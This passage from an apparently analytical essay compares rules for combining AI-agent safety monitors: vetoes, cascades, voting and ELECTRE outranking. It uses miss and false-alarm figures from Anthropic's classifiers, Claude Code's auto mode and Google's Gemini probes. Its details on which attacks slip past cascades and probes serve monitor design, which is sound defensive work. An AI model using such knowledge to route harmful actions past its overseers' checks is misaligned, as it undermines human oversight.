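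But setting a threshold for a rate of 0.1% is difficult, because even 10,000 harmless examples would produce only about ten false alarms to learn from. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) simulates what can happen with too little data. The simulation set thresholds for 12 independent signals so that none raised a false alarm in two calibration runs. On new data, the signals' individual false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and the combined rate was 98.5%.

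Thresholds can also become outdated when the traffic changes. Leong tested a monitor that detects changes in a classifier's scores. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when ordinary prompts came from a wider range of sources, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration.

### Comparing rules at the same false-alarm rate

A fair comparison between an any-alarm rule and a single monitor holds the false-alarm rate fixed, as Neyman and Pearson did when comparing statistical tests. With unchanged thresholds, the any-alarm rule always detects at least as much as any of its monitors alone. That is a poor reason to prefer it, because lowering a single monitor's threshold would also increase detection.

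Suppose the three example monitors' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Scores for detectable harm are shifted upward far enough that each monitor detects 80% of it at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If we set the thresholds so that each combining rule also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, each monitor's own rate under the any-alarm rule has to fall to 1.7%, which reduces its detection rate from 80% to 64%.

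| Rule, at a 5% combined false-alarm rate | Detection if every monitor detects every kind of harm | Detection if each kind is visible to one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 30% |
| Sum of the scores | 99.6% | 42% |
| Alarms from two of three | 98% | 23% |
| Any alarm | 95% | 65% |

When each monitor covers a different harm, the veto keeps its advantage under the stricter thresholds, but it detects only 65% of harmful actions, down from 82% when its false-alarm rate was 14.3%. When all the monitors can detect the same harms, the veto is still much better than one monitor alone, but it misses about 12 times as many harmful actions as the sum.

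Real collections of monitors probably fall between these extremes. In this example, the any-alarm rule outperforms the equal-weight sum once about 15% of harmful actions are visible to only one monitor. That figure depends on the assumed scores, but a veto can do better even when only a minority of harms are specialised.

### A test with one, two and three classifiers

Leong measured how detection changes as monitors are added to an any-alarm rule, using prompts rather than an agent's actions. An automated attack added 20 tokens of optimised text to harmful prompts so that one classifier would score them as safe, and 49 of 100 attacked prompts scored below that classifier's threshold. Leong then added up to three other classifiers, each of which raised an alarm if its score differed from the attacked classifier's by more than a threshold, set so that about 5% of clean prompts would exceed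 it.

| Additional classifiers | Prompts detected by the best combination | Detection rate | Combined false-alarm rate if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46 of 49 | 93.9% | 5% |
| Two | 48 of 49 | 98.0% | 9.8% |
| Three | 48 of 49 | 98.0% | 14.3% |

The last column applies the formula to the intended 5% rates, since Leong did not measure the combined rates. Leong also did not adjust the thresholds as the number of classifiers grew, so the two extra prompts caught by adding a second classifier are an upper limit on what it would add at a fixed false-alarm rate. The best single classifier might have caught those two prompts as well if it had been allowed twice as many false alarms. The third classifier detected nothing new and could only add false alarms.

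The choice of classifier mattered more than the number of classifiers. Llama Guard alone detected 37 of the 49 prompts, nine fewer than the best single classifier. Leong picked the best combinations using the same 49 prompts, so the results for one and two classifiers look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

### What the alerts do to a reviewer

Harmful actions are rare, so even a modest false-alarm rate can fill a review queue with harmless ones. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the bell curves are the same, but each kind of harm is visible to only one of the three monitors. The any-alarm rule then produces the following queues at three settings.

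| Combined false-alarm rate | Harmful actions in the queue | Harmless actions in the queue | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 8.2 | 1,425 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 6.5 | 500 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 4.1 | 100 | 4% |

At two minutes per alert, the longest queue would take about 48 hours to review and the shortest about three and a half.

Published results can look much better because their test data contain a larger share of harmful runs. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on a set of agent runs, 8.1% of which are harmful. A language model judge detects 95.4% of the harmful runs and flags 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts are real. A monitor based on fixed patterns detects 86% of the harmful runs but also flags 78% of the harmless ones, so only 8.9% of its alerts are real. If one run in a thousand were harmful, less than 2% of even the language model judge's alerts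 would be real.

General-purpose rules can be almost as indiscriminate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier test in which such rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. If each of those rules had a veto, nearly a third of ordinary work would have to wait for approval.

Adding reviewers helps only if they still pay attention. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions in the longest queue, the rate for testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about one of the eight the monitors flagged, out of 10 in total. To choose a setting, a company would need to know how quickly attention declines as alerts increase, which that single figure does not show. The longest queue contains twice as many harmful actions as the shortest, but 14 times as many alerts. It is worthwhile only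 if reviewers are at least half as likely to recognise each harmful action as they would be in the shortest queue.

If the system blocks flagged actions automatically, false alarms make the agent fail at more of its legitimate tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures this for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Without a guardrail, one agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. A guardrail with a false-alarm rate of 26.8% reduced this to 45.2%. Giving the same guardrail a camera image lowered its false-alarm rate to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but the image also made it easier for attacks to get through.

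### When two reviewers disagree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares how two kinds of organisation trade mistaken approvals of projects against mistaken rejections. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. In a hierarchy, it needs approval from two bureaus in turn. Letting either monitor block an action is the same as requiring both to approve it, so an any-alarm rule works like the hierarchy.

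If two reviewers each accept a project independently with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and a hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz observed that the choice depends on the projects with one approval and one rejection. One approval should be enough if those projects are profitable on average, and both reviewers should have to approve if they lose money.

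The same reasoning shows when a veto is worthwhile. Suppose two of the example monitors can both detect every kind of harm and review the same 10,000 actions. On average, they will disagree about 3.2 of the harmful actions and 949 of the harmless ones. Blocking every disputed action is worthwhile if one harmful action is worse than about 300 needless interventions. Leaking a customer database would easily meet that threshold, but an untidy edit to a draft would not. If each harmful action is visible to only one of the two monitors, they will disagree about 7.7 harmful actions, and the threshold falls to about 120 interventions.

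These figures assume fixed thresholds, and Sah and Stiglitz showed that letting reviewers adjust their standards can reverse a comparison between organisations. With fixed standards, a worse mix of projects favours the hierarchy. But when reviewers set their standards to suit the organisation, members of a hierarchy become more lenient than members of a polyarchy, because someone else must also approve whatever they pass. In one example with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy then earned more whenever good projects were in the minority. The Bonferroni correction makes the corresponding adjustment for monitors by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm when several monitors have a veto.

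A committee can require approval from one member, all members or any number in between. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, went on to study how many members should have to agree. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, applied the idea to 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Across four tasks, the models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai estimated the models' error rates on half of the items, used those rates to choose how many approvals to require, and measured the loss from the resulting mistakes on the other half.

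As the penalty for mistaken approvals rose, the best rule required more approvals, as the theory predicts. Choosing the number of approvals based on the error penalties, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Allowing for shared errors reduced it further to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from accounting for the penalties. Shared errors still matter for a veto because they make the other models more likely to approve a harmful action that one model has approved by mistake.

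## The case for consulting the monitors in order

An any-alarm rule can allow an action only after every monitor has checked it and none has raised an alarm. An ordered rule can stop at the first decisive result. Since nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, starting with a monitor that uses little compute and can clear most of them saves most of the compute needed to run a more demanding one.

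### From ranking options to judging one action

In lexicographic choice, a rule from decision theory, the chooser ranks the criteria by importance and picks the option that is better on the first one. The chooser turns to the second criterion only if the options tie on the first. Dictionaries order words this way, putting "azure" before "baby" because a comes before b, regardless of the later letters.

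A monitoring system judges one action at a time, so there are no ties between options. An inconclusive score, such as one between 0.2 and 0.8 in the deletion example, takes the place of a tie and sends the action to the next monitor. Each way a monitor can end the sequence is called an *exit*. A monitor can have a blocking exit, a clearing exit or both, and the last monitor needs both because no monitor comes after it.

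Which final decisions each monitor can make can matter more than the order. With B first, the rule allowed the deletion only because B could clear it. If B and C could only block, the deletion would have gone on to A, whose score of 0.9 would have blocked it.

### How the exits set the balance of errors

Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, studied decision rules that ask questions in a fixed order. At every question except the last, one answer settles the decision and the other leads to the next question. Paramedics use such a rule, with up to five questions, to sort casualties after a disaster. Anyone who can walk can wait for treatment, and the paramedic asks nothing more. Emergency doctors use another for patients with severe chest pain. Patients with a particular change in their heart trace go straight to the coronary care unit.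 Others go there only if chest pain is their main complaint and they have at least one further warning sign.

Three monitors in a fixed order allow four such trees. The table applies each tree to the three monitors from the case for adding. Each monitor has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and their errors are independent.

| First monitor can only | Second monitor can only | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Monitors run per harmless action |
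|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Block | 99.2% | 14.3% | 2.85 |
| Block | Clear | 92.8% | 5.2% | 2.00 |
| Clear | Block | 76.8% | 0.5% | 1.10 |
| Clear | Clear | 51.2% | 0.01% | 1.05 |

The tree with two blocking exits is an any-alarm rule, which blocks the action if any monitor raises an alarm. With two clearing exits, the tree blocks the action only if all three monitors raise an alarm.

Luan and colleagues proved that this ranking of the trees, from most to fewest alarms, holds however the scores are distributed. In longer trees, the first exit that differs determines which tree flags more. With five monitors, for example, a tree whose exits run clear, block, block, block never flags more actions than one whose exits run block, clear, clear, clear, even though it has more block exits. The tree that starts with a clear exit can block only actions that the first monitor flags, and the other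 tree blocks all of those.

Under the assumptions in the table, the four trees lose no accuracy. The best rule for equally good yes-or-no monitors depends only on the number of alarms, and no tree in the table clears an action with more alarms than one it flags. The tree in the second row, for instance, flags every action with two or more alarms, plus those flagged by the first monitor alone. Adding the monitors' scores could do better here only if the scores were graded. With a fourth monitor, however, a tree can clear an action with more alarms than one it blocks. For example, a tree with the exits block, clear, clear blocks an action flagged only by the first monitor but clears one flagged only by the second and third.

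Someone who knows roughly which error is worse can choose whether each exit blocks or clears. Luan and colleagues assigned points to each outcome in a test where half the cases were ones the tree should catch. When a miss lost 50 points and a false alarm lost 10, the tree with two blocking exits scored highest. When they swapped the penalties, it scored far below the other three. Harmful actions are much rarer than one in two, which favours clearing exits unless a miss is enormously worse than a false alarm.

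### Cost and speed

A *cascade*, in which a cheap monitor clears most actions and passes on the rest, has a simple cost. If the first monitor costs c₁ per action, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the actions, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues give figures for two cascades that Anthropic built. In one, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of the traffic, so the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second stage's. In the other, a probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the average is about 0.055. The cascade with the probe should therefore use about an eighth as much compute as the other, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

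Designers of a clearing cascade are free to put the stages in the cheapest order. Luan and colleagues found that the order of neighbouring stages with the same kind of exit has no effect on a tree's accuracy. If every monitor has to flag an action before the system blocks it, for example, it makes no difference which one goes first. Suppose monitor A passes on a share p of actions and monitor B a share q. Running A first is cheaper when

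c_A / (1 − p) < c_B / (1 − q),

that is, when A costs less for each action it clears.

A cascade also shortens the time an agent waits for its monitors, because most actions only go through the first one. In Claude Code's automatic mode, many actions skip the language model classifier. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project directory without it, since reading changes nothing and the user can reverse edits through version control. Other actions that no fixed rule allows go to a first stage that answers in one word, and only the flagged ones go to a second stage that reasons at length. Both stages read the same prompt apart from the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

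### Little data, visible reasons and no exchange rates

Ordered rules may also cope better than a weighted sum when labelled examples are scarce. Luan and colleagues compared the trees with the likelihood-ratio rule and with a majority vote that stops once the outcome is certain. They measured accuracy by d′, the distance between the signal and noise distributions in standard deviations. When every probability was known, the likelihood-ratio rule was the most accurate, with a d′ of 2.37, while the trees averaged 1.94 and the majority vote scored 1.92. On average, the trees used 1.75 of the three cues and the vote used 2.36, while the likelihood-ratio rule used all three.

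The ranking changed when the rules had to learn from examples. The likelihood-ratio rule did worse than the trees on small samples and overtook them only at around 200 cases. Luan and colleagues also simulated a more complex rule that updates a running likelihood ratio after each cue and stops when the evidence is strong enough. When checking cues carried a penalty, this rule needed roughly 800 cases to match the best trees, and about 1,500 if misses were also heavily penalized.

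This supports simple rules in general more than it supports ordering. The majority vote, which is a compensatory rule, worked as well as the trees on small samples. It did worse in the simulation when one kind of error mattered much more than the other, but only because the researchers fixed its thresholds and always required a majority. A company could require one alarm instead of two. The trees' remaining advantage is that they use fewer monitors.

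An ordered rule also leaves a short explanation. Every verdict comes from one exit, so a reviewer can see which monitor produced it and what threshold applied. By contrast, a sum of scores can block an action because several are middling, even if none is alarming by itself. According to Luan and colleagues, doctors have resisted formulas such as logistic regression partly because they could not see how these worked. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the log contains nothing about monitors that never ran.

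The last argument applies when monitors check separate requirements, such as privacy and budget. Adding their scores requires someone to decide how much privacy risk is worth a given saving, while an ordered rule needs only a ranking of the monitors and a threshold for each. Anthropic's classifier follows this kind of order within a single prompt, checking an action first against blocking rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against the user's intent.

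However, the thresholds bring back some of the trade-offs. If the authorisation monitor blocks at 0.8, a score of 0.79 has no effect once a later monitor clears the action. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would block more unauthorised actions and interrupt more legitimate ones. Choosing between the two thresholds means deciding how many interrupted legitimate actions are acceptable for each additional unauthorised action blocked, although only for one monitor at a time.

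### No later stage can recover what the first one clears

A clearing cascade can never detect a larger share of harmful actions than its weakest stage. Suppose the first stage detects 90% of them. It lets the other 10% through before any other monitor has run, so even a perfect second stage would leave the detection rate at 90%. A second stage that recognises 95% of the harmful actions it receives lowers the rate to 85.5%, and a third stage that also has to agree can only lower it further.

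Anthropic's figures for Claude Code give a real case. The table compares the first stage alone with the full cascade.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real harmful actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also released about 11% of the real harmful actions that the first stage had caught. Even a flawless second stage would have left the miss rate at 6.6%. Anthropic anticipated this and instructed the first stage to "err on the side of blocking", because a false alarm there leads only to a closer look. As a result, more actions go on to the second stage, which takes more resources to run.

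A step that can approve an action and end the review does the most damage when it is broad and comes early. Claude Code users can write standing rules that approve certain commands without a prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written one for shell commands. Some of these rules approve any command. Automatic mode sets the broadest ones aside, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most harm.

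Better information can increase the maximum share of attacks that the monitors catch, even where an extra stage cannot. After Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave it more context, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the published design, both stages read the same input, so such context also reaches the first stage.

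Guarantees about single monitors may also fail to carry over to the sequence. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that a cascade of image classifiers can wrongly certify that a tiny change to an image won't change its verdict, even when each classifier's own certificates are sound. They also proved that a weighted vote can preserve the guarantee.

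### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's safeguard against requests for help with weapons. The safeguard's monitors check conversations rather than an agent's actions, and they block by stopping the model's reply.

The previous-generation version used one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply. Its successor, the exchange classifier, read the two together. The two-stage cascade ran a smaller exchange classifier before a larger one. The production version replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's own activations.

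| System | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Paid testers, who could earn up to $35,000 for defeating a system, found the vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

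In the production version, the probe screens every exchange while the model is writing. It clears about 94.5% of them and passes on the other 5.5%, but it does not block by itself. For an exchange that it passes on, a larger classifier produces a second score, and the system combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Each z is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so zero means even odds. The rule is ordered because the probe is consulted first, but it is compensatory once both monitors' scores are combined. If the probe puts the chance of harm at 90%, its logit is 2.2. If the classifier then puts it at 5%, its logit is −2.9, and the combined score is −0.1, slightly below even odds. The classifier's low estimate has offset the probe's high one. If the probe had cleared the exchange, the classifier would have had no influence, however high its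 score.

Combining the scores helps because the two monitors make different mistakes. On attempts collected from earlier testing, the larger classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to score it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

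The saving in compute is large, but some of it is unrelated to ordering. Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but an updated second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, leaving about 1.8 for the cascade and other engineering changes. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe then cut compute by a further factor of eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run a large model, compared with 23.7% for the first version of the safeguard.

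The cascade also lets the probe flag many exchanges without annoying users, because the system refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe had refused them all itself, the refusal rate would have been 5.5% instead of 0.05%. The production version uses the least compute, but it refuses about 500 exchanges in a million, compared with about 360 for the two-stage cascade.

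The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. The four rates rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities respectively. If the production version had been as vulnerable as the last generation, its 198,000 test queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through. Testers in the programme found no single attack that worked on all eight questions against either the production version or the two-stage cascade. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks on the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

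### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade meant to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with hacking. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and blocks those that score above an upper one. For scores in between, a separate language model reads the prompt and decides. Anthropic's system keeps the probe's score in the final sum, whereas Google's discards it once the language model takes over. Google's probe can also block a prompt without further review, so its most confident false alarms go uncorrected.

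Kramár and colleagues compared the systems by a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models, gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, that means passing on about 2% of prompts, if those are of average length.

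The two monitors have different weaknesses, as the error rates for each one alone indicate.

| Test prompts | Probe alone | Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misses: attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: attacks disguised by another language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
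| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |

A cascade benefits from Flash only on the prompts that reach it. The probe alone misses more than two-fifths of the disguised attacks, and any that score below the lower threshold get through without being passed to Flash. Setting that threshold very low would send more of them to Flash, along with more harmless traffic.

The improvement in accuracy is uncertain, because the error bars for most settings overlap and Kramár and colleagues identified the best share of prompts to pass from the probe to the language model from the test results. The saving in cost is more certain, since a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models they compared it with. Passing on more prompts than the best share made the error rise again. At the extremes of its scale, the probe's verdicts were more reliable than the language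 model's verdicts that would have replaced them.

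## The case for requiring broad support and no strong objection

Under an any-alarm rule, a monitor's score either blocks the action or has no effect on the verdict. Outranking adds a middle level, where a score counts against the action but the other monitors' scores can outweigh it.

### Why Roy rejected systematic compensation

Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* traces the approach to France in the late 1960s, when practitioners of multi-criteria decision analysis had trouble applying weighted sums and other overall scores to practical problems. Bernard Roy of the Université de Paris-Dauphine developed ELECTRE, the best-known family of outranking methods.

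*The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods* (Roy, 1991) defines one option as outranking another if there are strong enough arguments that it is at least as good. ELECTRE methods assess this claim using *concordance*, the weighted share of the criteria that support it, and *discordance*, the strength of a single criterion's opposition to it.

*ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) uses an example to explain what the ELECTRE school dislikes about weighted sums. Two options are scored out of 10 on four equally important criteria, with higher scores being better.

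| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Second option | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

The first option has the higher average because its modest advantages on three criteria offset a deficit of 3.1 points on the fourth. Raising the second option's score on criterion 3 from 7.3 to 7.5 would be enough to reverse this ranking.

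An ELECTRE method can avoid both results. The analyst can treat differences of up to 1 point as too small to count, so the change from 7.3 to 7.5 has no effect. The analyst can also set a veto threshold of 3 points on each criterion. The first option's deficit of 3.1 exceeds that threshold, so the option cannot be judged at least as good as the second, whatever its other scores.

Ignoring small differences could be useful for monitors too. A language model's grades vary somewhat from one call to the next, so a tiny difference in score should not decide whether an agent may delete a directory.

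### Weights as votes

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much a change in one monitor's score offsets a change in another's. If monitor A has twice monitor B's weight, a rise of 0.1 in A's risk score cancels a fall of 0.2 in B's.

Roy compares the weights in ELECTRE to the number of representatives who vote for each criterion's point of view. If monitor A has two votes and monitor B has one, A's two votes count in full whenever its score is acceptable, whether 0.1 or 0.4. Putting a monitor's scores on a different scale doesn't change its number of votes, as long as the thresholds change with them.

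The exact weights often make no difference. Bouyssou points out that in the simplest ELECTRE method, they affect the result only by determining which groups of criteria reach the required majority. If a claim needs 60% support from three monitors, weights of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28 give the same results as equal weights, because in both cases it takes at least two monitors to reach 60%, and any two will do.

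Analysts can therefore find suitable weights by asking a safety team about realistic hypothetical cases. Suppose A and B rate an action as safe and C rates it as slightly risky. If the team would allow the action, the weights of A and B together must reach the required majority. Each answer narrows the range of acceptable weights, and nobody has to set a rate of exchange.

### How ELECTRE TRI reaches a verdict

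Most ELECTRE methods compare options with one another, but ELECTRE TRI sorts each option separately into ordered categories, which suits a system that has to judge one action at a time. *ELECTRE TRI 2.0a Methodological Guide and User's Manual*, by Mousseau, Slowinski and Zielniewicz, describes the calculation.

The first step is to set a *boundary profile*, which is the set of risk scores that a barely acceptable action would get from the monitors. Suppose the boundary profile is 0.5 on each of the three monitors, while the deletion scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The next step is to test whether the deletion is at least as safe as the boundary.

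Each monitor needs three thresholds, all measured from the boundary. The *indifference threshold*, q, is the largest excess risk that does not count against the claim, here 0.05. The *preference threshold*, p, is the excess at which the monitor no longer supports the claim at all, here 0.1. The *veto threshold*, v, is the excess at which one monitor's opposition is enough to defeat the claim, here 0.45.

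For a risk score r and a boundary score b, a monitor's concordance is

- 1 if r ≤ b + q
- 0 if r ≥ b + p
- (b + p − r) / (p − q) in between.

B and C score the deletion well below 0.5, so each has a concordance of 1. A scores it above 0.6, so its concordance is 0. With equal weights, the overall concordance is C = (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.667.

A monitor's discordance, d, is 0 up to a score of b + p and 1 from b + v upwards. In between, it is

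d = (r − b − p) / (v − p).

For A, this is (0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1) / (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.857. B and C have no discordance.

The next step combines support and opposition into a *credibility*. It starts at the overall concordance, and each monitor whose discordance exceeds that concordance reduces it by a factor of (1 − d) / (1 − C). For the deletion, this gives

0.667 × (1 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.286.

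Finally, the method accepts the claim if its credibility reaches a chosen *cutting level*. With a cutting level of 0.6, the system does not allow the deletion. Without the discordance step, the credibility would have been 0.667 and the system would have allowed the deletion.

The table shows what happens to other scores from A when B and C stay at 0.1.

| A's risk score | Overall concordance | A's discordance | Credibility | Allowed? |
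|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.667 | Yes |
| 0.84 | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.629 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.571 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.286 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 | No |

B and C can outvote A only if A's score is no higher than about 0.845. In this example, the method is close to a simple rule that allows an action if at least two monitors score it at about 0.56 or lower and none scores it above about 0.85.

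The formula still lets support partly offset opposition. If three more monitors also gave the deletion a score of 0.1, the overall concordance would rise to 0.833, the credibility would be 0.714, and the system would allow the deletion despite A's 0.9. A would have to give a score of 0.95 or more to block it regardless of the number of supporters. This offsetting matters because, according to Figueira and colleagues, ELECTRE methods are better suited to problems with more than five criteria. A company that wants a fixed veto can make it all-or-nothing, so that a score of 0.85, for example, always blocks the action.

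A single boundary between two categories may also be too rigid. For example, a company might accept more risk to the budget when an action involves no private data. *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2022) studies a later version of the method that allows several boundary profiles between two categories.

### Sending conflicts to a reviewer

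An average score of 0.37 could come from three monitors that each give an action 0.37, or from one that gives it 0.9 and two that give it about 0.1. Outranking can distinguish the two cases by also testing the reverse claim, that the boundary is at least as safe as the action.

For the deletion, only A supports the reverse claim, and B and C strongly oppose it, so its credibility is about 0.02. Neither claim holds, so the deletion and the boundary are *incomparable*. ELECTRE TRI's pessimistic procedure puts an option in the better category only if the option outranks the boundary, so it would block the deletion. The optimistic procedure puts an option there unless the boundary is clearly better, so it would allow the deletion.

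The pessimistic and optimistic procedures can give very different results. Mousseau and colleagues give an example with five criteria scored out of 100, where higher is better. One option scores 28 and 35 on two criteria but 90 and 95 on two others. The pessimistic procedure assigns it to the worst of three categories, and the optimistic procedure assigns it to the best.

A monitoring system could run both procedures and send the action to a person when they disagree. It would then allow an action with three scores of 0.37, block one with three scores of 0.7, and hold the deletion for review. This review queue would be more useful than one made up of actions with middling averages, because it would contain the cases in which at least one monitor has probably made a mistake or has evidence the others lack. It could also be long, because if each monitor detects a different kind of harm, most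 harmful actions and most false alarms will produce one high score and two low ones.

### The sorting model behind the method

Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*, simplify the pessimistic procedure. Their model has two categories, here "allow" and "do not allow". For each monitor i, someone chooses a set Aᵢ of satisfactory scores and a separate set Vᵢ of scores that trigger a veto. Scores in neither set are unsatisfactory but do not trigger a veto.

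Someone also lists the *sufficient coalitions*, the groups of monitors whose satisfaction is enough to allow an action. The only restriction on this list, F, is that adding a monitor to a sufficient coalition leaves it sufficient. The rule allows an action with scores x exactly when

{i : xᵢ ∈ Aᵢ} ∈ F, and no xᵢ is in Vᵢ.

In other words, the satisfied monitors have to form a sufficient coalition, and none may veto. Several familiar rules are special cases.

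| Sufficient coalitions | Vetoes | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only all the monitors together | None needed | Unanimity, which is the any-alarm rule |
| Any two of three monitors | None | Majority |
| Any single monitor | None | One approval is enough |
| Any group with enough total weight | Allowed | ELECTRE TRI with all-or-nothing thresholds |

Bouyssou and Marchant also worked out which patterns of verdicts such a rule can produce. Without vetoes, a pattern fits the model exactly when it meets two conditions. First, each monitor's scores have a consistent order, so a score that is better in one case is never worse in another. Second, each monitor's scores fall into at most two classes, and scores within a class are interchangeable. Allowing vetoes adds a third class, whose scores always lead to rejection.

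A safety team can use these conditions to check whether the model matches the team's own judgement. Suppose the team's verdict changes in one case when B's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and in another when it rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but the team sometimes allows actions with a score of 0.5. B's scores then fall into at least three classes, none of which is a veto, so no rule of this kind can reproduce the team's verdicts, though a weighted sum might.

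Under the second condition, the model also loses the difference between a score of 0.49 and a score of 0.01 if both are satisfactory. But even three levels per monitor can preserve much of the useful information.

The bell-curve example from the case for the any-alarm rule shows how much. Suppose each monitor in that example now has two thresholds. It vetoes at a high score that only 1% of harmless actions reach, and objects at a lower score that 9.5% reach. The system blocks an action after one veto or two objections, which gives a combined false-alarm rate of 5%.

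| Rule, at a 5% combined false-alarm rate | Detection if every monitor detects every kind of harm | Detection if each kind is visible to one monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 99.6% | 42% |
| Alarms from two of three | 98% | 23% |
| Any alarm | 95% | 65% |
| One veto or two objections | 98.5% | 62% |

The strongest argument for outranking is that it comes close to the best result in both columns, while each of the other rules does clearly worse in at least one. If some harms are visible to every monitor and the rest to only one, outranking detects more than the equal-weight sum once the second kind makes up about 5% of harms, and more than the any-alarm rule until it makes up about half. A company that doesn't know how specialised its monitors are would have good reason to choose outranking.

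The figures depend on the assumptions of bell curves and independent errors. A company that knew the proportions of harms in its own mix could also calculate the likelihood ratio for that mix, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other rule would detect more. Outranking's advantage here is that it works fairly well without that knowledge.

### Redundant monitors and net flows

A majority vote counts B and C as two votes even if they are nearly copies of each other. Fuzzy integrals deal with this by giving a weight to every possible group of monitors as well as to each monitor alone. The *Choquet integral* goes through the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies each increase by the weight of the group whose scores reach that level. For the deletion, all three monitors reach 0.1 and only A goes on to 0.9, so the result is

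0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × w(A).

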